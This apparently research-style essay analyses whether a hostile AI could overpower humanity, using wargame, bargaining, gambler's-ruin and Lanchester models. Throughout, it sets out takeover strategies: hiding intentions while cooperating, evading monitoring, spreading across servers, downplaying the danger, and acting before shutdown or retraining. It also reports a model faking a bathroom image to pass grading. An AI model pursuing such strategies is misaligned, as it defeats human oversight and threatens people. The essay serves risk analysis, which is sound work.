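| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | November 2026 |

The first figure comes from Mazeika and colleagues, the middle two from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last from Anthropic. On 240 projects, that is a rise from 6 successes to about 99 in just over a year. Some of the rise came from better tools and larger budgets. In the mid-2026 tests, for example, a second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved it or the money ran out.

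Freelance projects are more open-ended than proofs, because no program can grade them reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, while human judges gave it 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see how crude the actual design was. The AI systems' success rates stayed level or rose slightly on projects that had taken professionals longer.

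So the difficulty of checking results automatically is not a lasting barrier to AI. But the index leaves out the kinds of open-endedness that matter most in a conflict. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, work that involves dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Each project also came with a written brief and all the necessary files, and nobody was trying to make the AI fail.

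Tests that put back some of these difficulties give mixed results. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), a paper on testing AI outside controlled settings, describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The test involved one avoidable human intervention, and the agent at one point forgot where it had stored some login details.

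The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, and the models had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models scored 65 per cent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including newer versions of those two, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

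The gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe is real, but the Remote Labor Index shows that AI can improve very quickly at loosely defined work, so it would be unwise to rely on AI remaining bad at it. The limits that Barak and Edelman describe are more durable where they come from the world itself, because even a better model can't observe what hasn't happened yet.

### People can change the rules too

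Without fixed rules, people also have options that a chess player doesn't. They can disconnect a system, outlaw a practice or change what their computers will accept. Some of these changes would leave an AI with fewer options. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI tools to write far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure, which would prevent many attacks.

Other changes would restore the turn-taking found in games. If a bank holds every large transfer for a day and requires a person to approve it, an attacker who can act in seconds still has to wait. The delay also inconveniences honest customers, so banks have a reason to shorten it when nothing seems wrong.

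Rules cause some of the delays in real life, and people may decide to remove those delays. New drugs take years to reach patients partly because of clinical trials, and Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether computer simulation and different regulations could speed up testing. Faster testing could benefit society a great deal, but it could also remove delays that would have slowed a hostile AI.

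Real-world testing is hard to replace entirely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a medical prediction tool that did well in internal tests but much worse in hospitals. An AI's untried weapon could likewise work less well than the AI expected.

However, people can respond only to a move they know about, and changing a law or replacing software often takes months. A response may leave other weaknesses open, as when KataGo's developers blocked one method of attack and researchers soon trained attackers that found others. An AI with enough influence could also help write the new rules.

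### Which kinds of openness favour skill?

The lack of fixed rules helps the more intelligent side most when there are many untried options and it can test them privately with little effort. For example, an AI searching for security flaws in software can run its own copy of a program, try an attack thousands of times without anyone noticing, and wait to use it until it works reliably. Humanity's lead in soldiers or factories makes little difference to that search, though defenders with equally good AI could search the same program first.

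A plan to turn two governments against each other depends on how hundreds of people react to one another over months, and the AI could try it only once. Intelligence would help the AI understand those people and change the plan as events unfolded, but the AI couldn't calculate the outcome in advance the way a chess engine calculates a forced mate. An AI that understood this would prefer plans it could test, and might wait for a better moment to use them.

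Unpredictability isn't automatically good for humanity, either. Suppose chance alone decides a fraction f of conflicts, with each side equally likely to win, and humanity would win the others with probability p. Its overall chance of winning is:

(1 − f) × p + f / 2

Chance helps whichever side would probably have lost without it. Suppose the share of contests decided by a fair coin toss, f, is 40 per cent. This would raise humanity's probability of winning from 10 per cent to 26, but lower it from 90 per cent to 74.

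Barak and Edelman's argument should therefore reassure people who think superior skill would otherwise decide the conflict. Someone who already believes humanity's lead is large enough has reason to want fewer surprises. But the even split in this example may be unfair to humanity, because a side with more people, money and equipment can usually survive more bad luck.

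## Can the weaker but more capable side choose when and where to fight?

A player who gives queen odds starts the game without a queen and can't get it back by waiting. Leela can avoid exchanges and shuffle its pieces, but it can't add material before the game starts. An AI in conflict with people might be able to build up its resources before it fights. If it is too weak to win today, it can keep doing its assigned work and put off the fight until the balance of power has changed.

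The possibility that an AI could wait to fight threatens the location claim, because humanity's lead is useful only if the fight starts while people still have it. It doesn't affect the existence claim, because an AI that decides to wait has worked out that it would probably lose now.

### Would people find a hostile AI in time?

titotal's hopeful case depends on people catching a rogue AI early, while it still needs their power and servers. However clever the AI is, titotal writes, it would struggle to outthink a missile flying towards its server farm at 800 km/h.

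One reader replied that the argument fails because it assumes the AI would be "caught early on". Detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, the reader wrote, and "a malevolent AGI isn't going to politely announce itself at its weakest position". The reader thought that if people did find it on a laboratory's servers, it would probably have already escaped or learned how to scramble the missile's guidance. Another reader suggested that the AI might launch the missile, leaving people no time to think.

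These replies are convincing if the AI is already far more capable than people when it first has something to hide. But developers build weaker systems before stronger ones, and a system could be hostile before it is good at hiding it. If such a system made a clumsy attempt, people would have reason to check its successors, though they still wouldn't know which ones were hostile.

Hiding also limits what an AI can do. Secretly stealing money or renting servers may leave evidence. An AI that only does its assigned work leaves nothing to find except its intentions, but it gains only what people choose to give it. That could be a great deal if companies and governments keep handing decisions to AI, so patient cooperation may be both the safest strategy for a hostile AI and the hardest to detect. Monitoring is already limited, since people at Anthropic read only a tiny share of the transcripts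 that its software flags.

### Fabius and Mao

A protracted strategy avoids a decisive fight while waiting for the balance to change. It is also called Fabian, after the Roman general Quintus Fabius Maximus. Rome made Fabius dictator in 217 BC, after the Carthaginian general Hannibal had destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene. Fabius followed Hannibal around Italy, kept to high ground where Hannibal's cavalry was less useful, and attacked foraging parties, but refused a pitched battle.

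Many Romans thought this was cowardly. In 216 BC Rome sought a battle at Cannae and lost tens of thousands of men in a day. It then largely returned to Fabius's approach. Hannibal stayed in Italy until 203 BC without winning the war, and lost to the Romans in Africa the following year.

Fabius is a poor model for the AI, even though both avoid a battle they would lose, because Rome was weaker only in battle. The ancient historian Polybius wrote that Hannibal came down from the Alps with about 26,000 men, while Rome and its allies had more than 700,000 men able to bear arms. Rome could replace a lost army much more easily than Hannibal, who was far from home, could replace his losses.

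Hannibal was therefore in Leela's position, with more skill and less material, and the delay worked against him. Delay helps whichever side gains more with time, which isn't always the weaker side. An AI would benefit from a Fabian strategy only if its power grew faster than people's ability to resist it.

Mao Zedong's plan for China's war against Japan relied on similar reasoning. In his 1938 lectures "On Protracted War", Mao predicted three stages: strategic defence, stalemate and counter-offensive (Wang, *Mao Zedong's Important Thesis on the Strategic Stalemate Stage*). China would first give up territory to gain time. Guerrillas would then wear down an overstretched enemy while China built up its strength, and regular armies would finally drive the enemy out. Mao called the stalemate the most difficult period and the "pivot of the change".

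In *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao criticizes people who expected a short war. Some thought three months of fighting would bring in Soviet troops, and others, after a single Chinese victory, wanted to treat the next campaign as almost decisive. He expected delay to favor China because it had far more land and people than Japan and could grow stronger while Japan ran short of men. Japan surrendered in 1945, after heavy defeats by the United States and before China had launched the general counter-offensive Mao described. The war therefore never properly tested the last stage of his strategy, in which the side that has been waiting has to win in open battle.

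### How often weaker sides win wars

To find out how weak states and rebels beat strong opponents, Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined wars fought between 1800 and 1998. A war counted as asymmetric if:

(F_S × N_S / 2) / (F_W × N_W) ≥ 5

F is the size of a side's armed forces, N is its population, and S and W mark the stronger and weaker sides. The formula halves the stronger side's total to allow for its commitments elsewhere. The ratio was about 49 for the United States against North Vietnam. The threshold is lower than it sounds because the formula multiplies armed forces by population, so a side with 3.2 times the armed forces and 3.2 times the population would meet it.

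The stronger side won a little over 70 per cent of these wars. Arreguín-Toft argues that the result depends on how the two sides' strategies combine. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces. An indirect one tries to break the enemy's will, through guerrilla war if the weaker side uses it, or through what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism if the stronger side does. Barbarism means systematically breaking the laws of war, for example by killing civilians. The Vietnam War included all four combinations:

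| Stronger side's strategy | Weaker side's strategy | Expected winner | Example from Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Stronger | US forces won the pitched battles |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla war | Weaker | US search-and-destroy missions failed |
| Barbarism | Direct defence | Weaker | US bombing of the North failed |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla war | Stronger | A US assassination programme crippled the guerrillas' leadership |

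When both sides used the same type of strategy, the stronger side won 76 per cent of wars. When one side used a direct strategy and the other an indirect one, the weaker side won 63 per cent, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. Arreguín-Toft attributes the weaker side's success to delay, because a powerful country expects a quick victory and its public and leaders lose patience when it doesn't come.

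The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Arreguín-Toft's figures for each half-century imply that only about 22 of some 170 wars pitted a direct strategy against an indirect one, so the 63 per cent rests on about 14 victories by the weaker side. He also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side.

Strategy doesn't fully explain the trend over time, either. The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), a summary of Arreguín-Toft's later book, puts the weaker side's share of victories at 11.8 per cent in 1800–1849 and 51.2 per cent (22 of 43 wars) in 1950–1999. In the original article, only about eight wars after 1950 combined the two types of strategy, so most of those 22 victories must have some other explanation.

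### Would humanity lose interest?

An older explanation is that strong countries lose small wars because they have less at stake. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, points out that Vietnamese and Algerian fighters could not invade the United States or France. Each war was total for them but limited for their opponents, whose governments had to justify its cost against other spending. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, the United States had less than 0.25 per cent of its population in Vietnam.

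Arreguín-Toft objects that a country's power is a poor guide to how much it cares about a war. Britain fought hard in South Africa because it believed its empire depended on the sea route to India, and American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their country's credibility.

Neither account transfers easily to a war from which humanity couldn't withdraw. Mack writes that the political limits largely disappear when both sides are fighting for survival. Britain suspended elections during the Second World War, and the firebombing of German cities caused little outrage among the British public, whereas the bombing of Vietnam caused widespread protest in the United States. Based on Mack's account, we would expect people to use far more of their resources if they understood that an AI threatened their survival, which supports titotal's case.

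But people act on what they believe is at stake. If an AI seemed like only an expensive nuisance, they would weigh switching off the data centres it used against keeping hospitals and businesses running. They would then be fighting a limited war in Mack's sense, even if their survival depended on winning. A hostile AI would therefore gain a lot by making the danger seem small.

The AI would also need a sanctuary and a population willing to support it, which Arreguín-Toft says every guerrilla force needs. Its sanctuary might be servers that nobody knew it was using, and its supporters might be customers who depended on its work. But an enemy can take a sanctuary away. In the nineteenth century, Russian troops cut down most of Chechnya's forests to reach the mountain strongholds with heavy artillery. Cutting off an AI's computers could similarly deprive it of its sanctuary.

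These wars are a poor guide to an AI takeover for two reasons. First, Arreguín-Toft left out the few wars in which the balance of forces moved sharply towards equality, which is the change a growing AI would be waiting for. The win rates therefore show how often weak sides outlast strong ones rather than how often they catch up. Second, the rebels Mack describes usually won by surviving until their opponent withdrew, so their victories are little evidence of whether an AI could take control of the world.

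If the AI instead became the stronger side, people might turn to guerrilla war, which leaves their homes and families within the enemy's reach. Arreguín-Toft notes that this strategy depends on some restraint from the enemy. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in British camps during the South African War, although Britain hadn't intended their deaths. A hostile AI might show no restraint.

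### What waiting costs the AI

An AI would deliberately hide and wait only if it could make long plans and stick to them, its planning included ways of taking power, and it cared about results far enough in the future. For example, an AI that cares only about delivering coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes five years.

Even then, taking power has to look better than the alternative. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at W, a failed one at F and its best peaceful future at B. W already allows for any reluctance it has about lying to people or harming them. If s is the chance of success, it will try only if:

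s > (B − F) / (W − F)

If W is 100, B is 60 and F is 0, the AI needs more than a 60 per cent chance of winning. If failure is much worse for it, with F at −50, the threshold rises to 73 per cent. If F is 0 but the AI's best peaceful future is worth only 20, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

Many arguments for expecting a takeover assume an AI so powerful that s is close to 1. Such an AI would attempt a takeover even if it wanted only slightly more than people would give it. A weaker AI's decision depends much more on how good its peaceful future would be and how much it dislikes failure. Sceptics add that people already live among powerful agents whose values they don't share, and those agents rarely try to seize everything. The usual reply is that no person or company has ever had a good chance of succeeding.

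An AI with a low chance of success may wait rather than give up, but waiting is risky. People may detect the AI, retrain it, or replace it with a newer model that has different goals. Replacement can happen quickly. Claude Fable 5, for example, had a successor within about half a year. A rival AI might also seize power first, or expose the waiting AI to gain people's trust.

Suppose the combined risk that one of these things ends its plans is h per month. If the AI would succeed with probability s now and s′ next month, waiting improves its chances only if:

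(1 − h) × s′ > s

If a hidden AI's plans had a 5 per cent risk of being foiled each month, they would have a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year and a 16 per cent chance of lasting three. The AI should wait another month if that would raise its chance of success from 10 to 12 per cent, but act now if waiting would raise it only from 80 to 82. It might therefore act before victory was certain.

This calculation leaves out whatever the AI gains from its ordinary existence while it waits, which would give it a reason to wait longer. But better monitoring could push an AI to act sooner, from a weaker position, or to decide that no takeover was worth attempting. Either would be better for people than a secret plan that kept improving, though an early attempt could still do a lot of damage.

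### Why the declining side may attack

An AI that expects to become stronger also has a reason to hide its growth, since people who notice it may attack before they lose their lead. Political scientists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem, and it can cause a war.

War destroys things that both sides want, so there are settlements that both would prefer to fighting, as Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* explains. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 per cent of what they are fighting over, each can expect to get 40 per cent by fighting. Both would do better under any division that gives each of them more than 40 per cent.

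As *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises, James Fearon's 1995 paper "Rationalist Explanations for War" gave two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Robert Powell later showed that problems of trust can lead to war even when both sides fully know each other's strength.

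Suppose people and an AI divide one unit of resources now and another later. War destroys 20 per cent of the resources, and whoever wins a war now controls what is left of both units. People would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war now, but a 20 per cent chance later.

1. If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 units.
2. If they keep the peace, the AI could later expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 units from a war, so it would accept no less in a deal.
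3. People would keep at most 0.36 of the later unit. Even if the AI gave them everything now, their total would be only 1.36.

People therefore do better by attacking, however much the AI concedes today. Both sides would gain if the AI could bind itself to take only half of the later unit. People would get 1.5 units instead of the 1.44 they could expect from war, and the AI would get 0.5 instead of 0.16. But nothing would make the AI keep that promise once it was stronger.

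Whether a deal is possible depends on how far people's chance of winning later falls. If it fell only to 50 per cent, the AI could demand 0.4 units and peace could give people up to 1.6, so a deal would be possible.

Historians have used this reasoning to explain real attacks. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 because it feared Russia's growing strength. The rising side can also foresee such an attack and may strike first.

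### Bargaining with an AI

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human-level power and argues that war with them would be unusually likely. AI capabilities could rise steadily as developers used more data and computing power. They could also jump unexpectedly, or accelerate as AI systems improved their successors. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because the sides can't adjust a bargain gradually and the declining side has little time to find allies or catch up.

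An off switch would be particularly hard to bargain over. An AI that agreed to have one, or people who agreed to remove it, would be weaker in every later negotiation. Goldstein compares this with the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would gain a lasting military advantage. An agreement about whether an AI may improve itself raises the same problem.

The two sides may also disagree about who would win. If war destroys 20 per cent of the resources, no settlement can satisfy both sides when their estimates of one side's chance of winning differ by more than 25 percentage points. A gap that large could easily arise, because test scores don't translate into chances of victory and nobody has fought such a war before. Goldstein expects some people to be overconfident because they can't imagine AI systems as anything but obedient.

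Concealment makes both problems worse. People can't bargain with an opponent they don't know exists, and an AI that reveals itself to negotiate also shows them what to attack. It might be safest for the AI to stay hidden until it no longer needs a bargain.

A war would also be difficult to keep limited. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, while an AI might have no civilians or territory of its own. Its data centres might stand inside human cities, so people couldn't bomb them without killing other people. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy if the city were attacked.

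The most practical of Goldstein's proposals deal with the causes of war. Better tests of AI capabilities would make it easier to agree on who would win, and limits on how fast those capabilities grow would reduce the shift in power. Trade would make peace more valuable to both sides. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments to each other that people can't. Between AIs and people, this would solve the commitment problem only if people could verify what an AI had committed to.

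All of this assumes that neither side is overwhelmingly stronger. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein's LessWrong introduction to the paper, thinks a hostile AI is more like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein accepts that the model stops working at such extremes. It would still apply before an AI became that powerful, when people would also have the most to bargain with.

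### A formal model of confrontation

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, January 2026) models when an AI would rather fight people than risk being switched off. The AI receives one unit of reward for each time step it is running, and people switch it off with probability p per step. It can end that risk by seizing control, at a one-off penalty C. The AI values a reward one step later at a fraction γ of the same reward now, so a patient AI has a γ close to 1.

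An AI that never fights can expect a total reward of 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)). One that seizes control immediately gets γ / (1 − γ) − C. Fighting is therefore better for the AI if the cost is below:

C* = γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, C* is 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove the risk. With γ at 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, it would give up only 3.7 steps' worth. A very short-sighted AI wouldn't fight even if fighting did it no damage.

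Saklakov then adds people who know exactly what the AI wants. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, they can't safely trust it, so they try to shut it down first. Peace is stable only if fighting would leave the AI worse off, either because it cares about people or because it would lose too much in a takeover.

The model can't show whether a weak AI would wait for a better time to fight, because Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that its cost never changes. Under those assumptions, waiting brings no military benefit, so the AI either fights at once or never does. If a takeover can fail and leave the AI with nothing, the patient AI in the first example needs at least a 51 per cent chance of success to choose to fight, even when fighting costs nothing. With a lower chance, it would cooperate for now, and might hide its intentions if it expected its chances to improve.

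People who couldn't see an AI's intentions would have to choose between trusting it, though it might be hostile, and switching it off, though it might be harmless. Saklakov warns that checking an advanced system's incentives could require an impractical amount of computation.

The formula also suggests that the threat of shutdown can provoke a fight. If people cut the risk of shutdown from 1 per cent per step to 0.1 per cent, the largest loss the patient AI would accept to seize control falls from 48.75 to about 8. An AI that expects people to leave it running has much less reason to attack them. But the ability to switch an AI off is people's main advantage in titotal's early-discovery case, and they would be unwise to give it up without good evidence of what the AI would do next.

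## Do small advantages compound over a long contest?

A chess game usually ends within a hundred moves. A contest between people and an AI could last for years and consist of thousands of encounters, such as thefts, lawsuits and business deals. Suppose the AI does slightly better than people in each encounter, but people begin with nine times its resources. Whether the AI overtakes them depends heavily on how much is at stake in each encounter and whether having more resources makes it easier to win.

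### The gambler's ruin

Mathematicians have a simple model of such a contest, called the gambler's ruin. Two players share N units. In each round the loser gives the winner one unit, and they continue until one of them has everything. A player starts with i units and wins each round with probability p. As Sigman (2009) shows in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, that player's chance of taking everything is:

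P = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

Here q is 1 − p, the chance of losing a round. If p is exactly one half, the formula becomes i/N.

If an AI starts with 10 of 100 units, and each round transfers one unit from the loser to the winner, winning 55 per cent of rounds gives it about an 87 per cent chance of taking everything. If it won only half the rounds, its chance would be 10 per cent. The 87 per cent figure comes from the formula (1 − (q/p)^10) / (1 − (q/p)^100), where p is the AI's chance of winning a round and q is its chance of losing. Here q/p is about 0.82, its tenth power is 0.134, and its hundredth power is practically zero.

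In chess, a player who scores 55 per cent is about 35 Elo points stronger than the opponent, a difference few players would notice in a single game. With a nine-to-one lead, people have at least an even chance only if the AI wins no more than 51.7 per cent of rounds, which is equivalent to a rating advantage of 12 points.

A bigger lead would hardly help people in this model. If they had 9,990 units instead of 90, the AI's chance of winning would still be 87 per cent. The number of losses the AI can survive matters much more. Its chance is 18 per cent if it starts with one unit, 63 per cent with five and 98 per cent with 20, so most of its risk comes near the beginning. This is an argument for finding a hostile AI early, as titotal hoped people would.

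The contest would also be long, averaging about 766 rounds by a formula in Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must*, an introduction to the mathematics of betting. At one round a week, that is nearly 15 years.

### Many small rounds or a few large ones

Raising the stakes of each round lowers the AI's chance of winning. If the AI starts with 10 units out of 100 and each round is for ten units, losing the first round ruins it, and its chance of winning falls from 87 per cent to 21. The table shows the effect of other stakes from the same starting position.

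| Units at stake per round | AI's chance if it wins 55% of rounds | Average number of rounds | AI's chance if it wins 51% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 1,764 | 55% |
| 1 | 87% | 766 | 34% |
| 2 | 63% | 267 | 21% |
| 5 | 34% | 47 | 14% |
| 10 | 21% | 11 | 12% |

Luck largely averages out over hundreds of small rounds, so the better player's edge shows in the result. The less skilled side is better off playing a few large rounds, which leave much more to chance.

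The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved the second half of this rule. They showed that the best strategy for a gambler who needs to reach a target and has less than an even chance of winning each bet is "bold play", which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, credits Sheldon Ross with the matching result that a gambler who has the advantage and must bet whole units should bet one unit at a time.

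People with 90 units and a 45 per cent chance of winning each round should therefore stake ten units at once, which is all the AI has. If they lose, the AI has 20, so they stake 20, and then 40 if they lose again. By Siegrist's equations for bold play, their overall chance of winning is 86 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if they staked one unit at a time.

But in that game the casino has to accept whatever stake the gambler chooses, and an AI would not have to accept a fight for everything it had. Pontiggia's (2005) *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities* begins with a version in which each player separately decides how much to risk. If the odds are fixed and one player risks one unit at a time, the other can do no better than to do the same. A larger stake only increases what a player can lose, because what they can win depends on the opponent's stake. If both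 play this way, the contest is the slow kind that favours the AI.

People would need a way to put all of the AI's resources at risk at once, such as finding every machine it runs on and cutting the power. That would be much harder if the AI spread itself across many companies' servers and stole a little from each.

Small encounters can also escalate. If an AI is hiding and someone traces one of its thefts, people may use every means they have to stop it. If each round has a 1 in 200 chance of exposing the AI, its chance of getting through 766 rounds unnoticed is only about 2 per cent. The AI might therefore prefer fewer rounds, even though each would be riskier, or limit itself to gains that look legitimate.

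### When resources improve the odds

We have so far made the strong assumption that the AI wins 55 per cent of rounds however much each side owns. But more resources can improve a side's odds. A company with more money can hire more lawyers for a lawsuit, and an army with more soldiers can send more of them to each battle. Schweinsberg notes that even Dubins and Savage's rule can fail when the odds change with the gambler's fortune.

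Pontiggia also analyses a game in which staking more improves a player's odds. If people stake a units and the AI stakes b, people win the round with probability:

w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

The weight w measures how effective people's units are compared with the AI's. When w is 0.45, people have a 45 per cent chance of winning a round with equal stakes, as before. Pontiggia proves that if the less effective side stakes everything each round and the other side stakes one unit, neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

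With 90 units against one, people have a 98.7 per cent chance of winning the first round. They need ten wins in a row, because they would lose everything in a single defeat, but their overall chance is still 88 per cent. To break even, the AI would need to be about 6.8 times as effective as people, unit for unit, whereas an advantage of 7 per cent was enough in the gambler's ruin.

The same small edge therefore gives the AI an 87 per cent chance of taking everything if people cannot use their resources in each round, and a 12 per cent chance if they can.

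### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for battles in which numbers matter even more. Call the two sides red and green. R and G are the numbers of units they have left, and r and g are the rates at which each unit destroys enemy units:

dR/dt = −g × G and dG/dt = −r × R

Each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are firing and how effective they are. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that one quantity stays constant throughout the battle:

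r × R² − g × G²

A side's strength is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If red is stronger, green runs out of units first and red wins. The number is squared because a larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A side outnumbered ten to one needs units 100 times as effective to match its opponent, while a side outnumbered nine to one needs units 81 times as effective.

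*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives an example in which red has twice as many units as green, but green's units are three times as effective. Red wins with half its force left, because the model squares the advantage in numbers, and the resulting factor of four exceeds green's factor of three. But if green can fight one half of red's force and then the other, green wins with 58 per cent of its own units left.

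Dividing a force into N equal groups that fight in turn cuts its strength by a factor of N. An AI outnumbered nine to one, with units twice as effective as people's, would win if it could fight people's forces in 41 equal groups, one at a time. Coordination among people could therefore matter as much as the size of their forces.

The larger side also has to find something to shoot at. MacKay considers a small, very effective force that can easily find targets among a large number of enemies. The enemies have trouble finding anyone to attack, so adding more of them doesn't increase the damage they do. MacKay's equations for the early part of such a battle are:

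dR/dt = −g × G × R / R₀ and dG/dt = −r × G

R₀ is the large force's original size. Suppose green has 10 units, red has 90, and each green unit is 30 times as effective as a red one. The square law would give red an easy victory, since 30 is far below 81, the square of red's nine-to-one advantage in numbers. But under these equations, red is down to about 17 units by the time green has lost half its force. Even if red could then find and attack green normally, green's five remaining units would win.

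An AI would have a similar advantage if people didn't know where it was. They might have nine times as many computers, soldiers and factories but be unable to use most of them against it.

### Do real battles follow the square law?

The evidence for the square law is poor. The best evidence comes from the American invasion of Iwo Jima in 1945, which J. H. Engel analysed in 1954 using daily records of American troop strength. According to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), a later analysis found that the square law accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the data. But two rival laws accounted for 90 and 94 per cent, so a good fit in one battle is weak evidence for any of them.

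Lanchester's laws have fitted larger battles less well. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used detailed daily data from these two Second World War battles. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well, and with suitable values for effectiveness they all gave about the same results. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) had already rejected both the square law and the simpler linear law for the Ardennes, after adding data on air attacks.

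The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on land battles, none of which established the square law. The institute, which studies military history, supplied the data for all nine. It adds that Lanchester did not expect the law to apply to ground combat, and MacKay says he intended it for air combat.

Researchers have tried several alternatives. Under the linear law, a side's strength is proportional to its numbers, as in hand-to-hand fighting, where a soldier can face only one opponent at a time. Under the logarithmic law, a side's losses depend on its own size and the enemy's effectiveness, but not on the enemy's numbers. MacKay also cites D. S. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which implies that strength grows with numbers to the power of 0.7.

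| Law | Effectiveness needed when outnumbered ten to one |
|---|---|
| Square | 100 times the enemy's |
| Linear | 10 times |
| Hartley's estimate | 5 times |
| Logarithmic | Any advantage |

The last row assumes that an army gives up after losing a fixed share of its troops. *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Rubio-Campillo, 2016) compared the laws on more than a thousand battles fought between 1620 and 1905. A version of the logarithmic law in which armies tire as they fight explained the casualties best.

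Terrain may explain some of the differences. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, researchers staged battles in a video game and between real ants. Small armies of strong fighters did better against large armies of weak ones on complex terrain. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, explains in its account of the study, *Ant warfare*, that a large army has trouble surrounding its opponents in tunnels, alleyways or other difficult terrain.

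So the hundredfold figure is a poor guide to how far ahead an AI would have to be. Most of the evidence from land battles suggests a smaller advantage in quality could make up for being outnumbered. The evidence supports the opposite assumption, that numbers don't matter, only under the logarithmic law. All of these battles were between human armies of broadly similar kinds, so they provide little evidence about differences in quality as large as those people might face against an AI.

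### Growing faster than everyone else

The gambler's ruin only moves resources between the players, and Lanchester's equations only destroy them. An AI could also overtake people by producing more, without taking anything from them. Suppose a group with a share s of the world's output grows at a rate g per year, while everyone else's output grows at a rate h. The group overtakes the rest after:

t = ln((1 − s) / s) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

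A group that starts with 1 per cent of total output and grows by 30 per cent a year would take about 20 years to overtake the rest, if the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. If the group grew by 5 per cent a year instead, it would take about 240 years.

The difference in growth rates matters much more than the size of the head start. If the group began with 0.1 per cent of output instead of 1 per cent, it would still catch up in about 30 years, only a decade later. But if the rest of the world copied enough of the group's methods to grow at 20 per cent, a group that began with 1 per cent would need 57 years, and if the rest of the world grew as fast as the group, the group would never catch up.

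The debate about compounding is largely about whether a leader can keep growing faster than everyone else. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological or other lead large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". He thought an AI project might gain such a lead if its system improved quickly enough.

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that small advantages are unlikely to compound in this way. He thinks progress usually comes from many small innovations made in different places, and that useful ones spread. A project that moved ahead would still depend on other people's work, and those people would learn from the project.

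### Could a leader stop others from catching up?

The most detailed recent treatment of this question, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), is about countries rather than a hostile AI. It starts from the possibility that growth will keep accelerating once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because an economy could then turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

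If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. If growth accelerates with size, the larger one pulls away. Forethought illustrates this with the equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k sets how fast it grows. Taken literally, the equation makes output infinite after a finite time, so it can describe only a temporary period of growth. If two economies start with 55 and 45 per cent of total output, the larger one's share rises to 76 per cent after 90 per cent of the time it would take to reach infinite output, and to 96 per cent after 99 per cent of that time.

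The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, but the countries that produce the rest could trade with one another and grow faster as a group. A country or alliance would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks a country leading in AI could reach that share. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

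Such a country would still depend on other countries for goods it couldn't easily make, such as the machines used to produce advanced chips. Replacing these imports would slow its growth for a while, but Forethought expects that a country growing very fast could withstand the delay.

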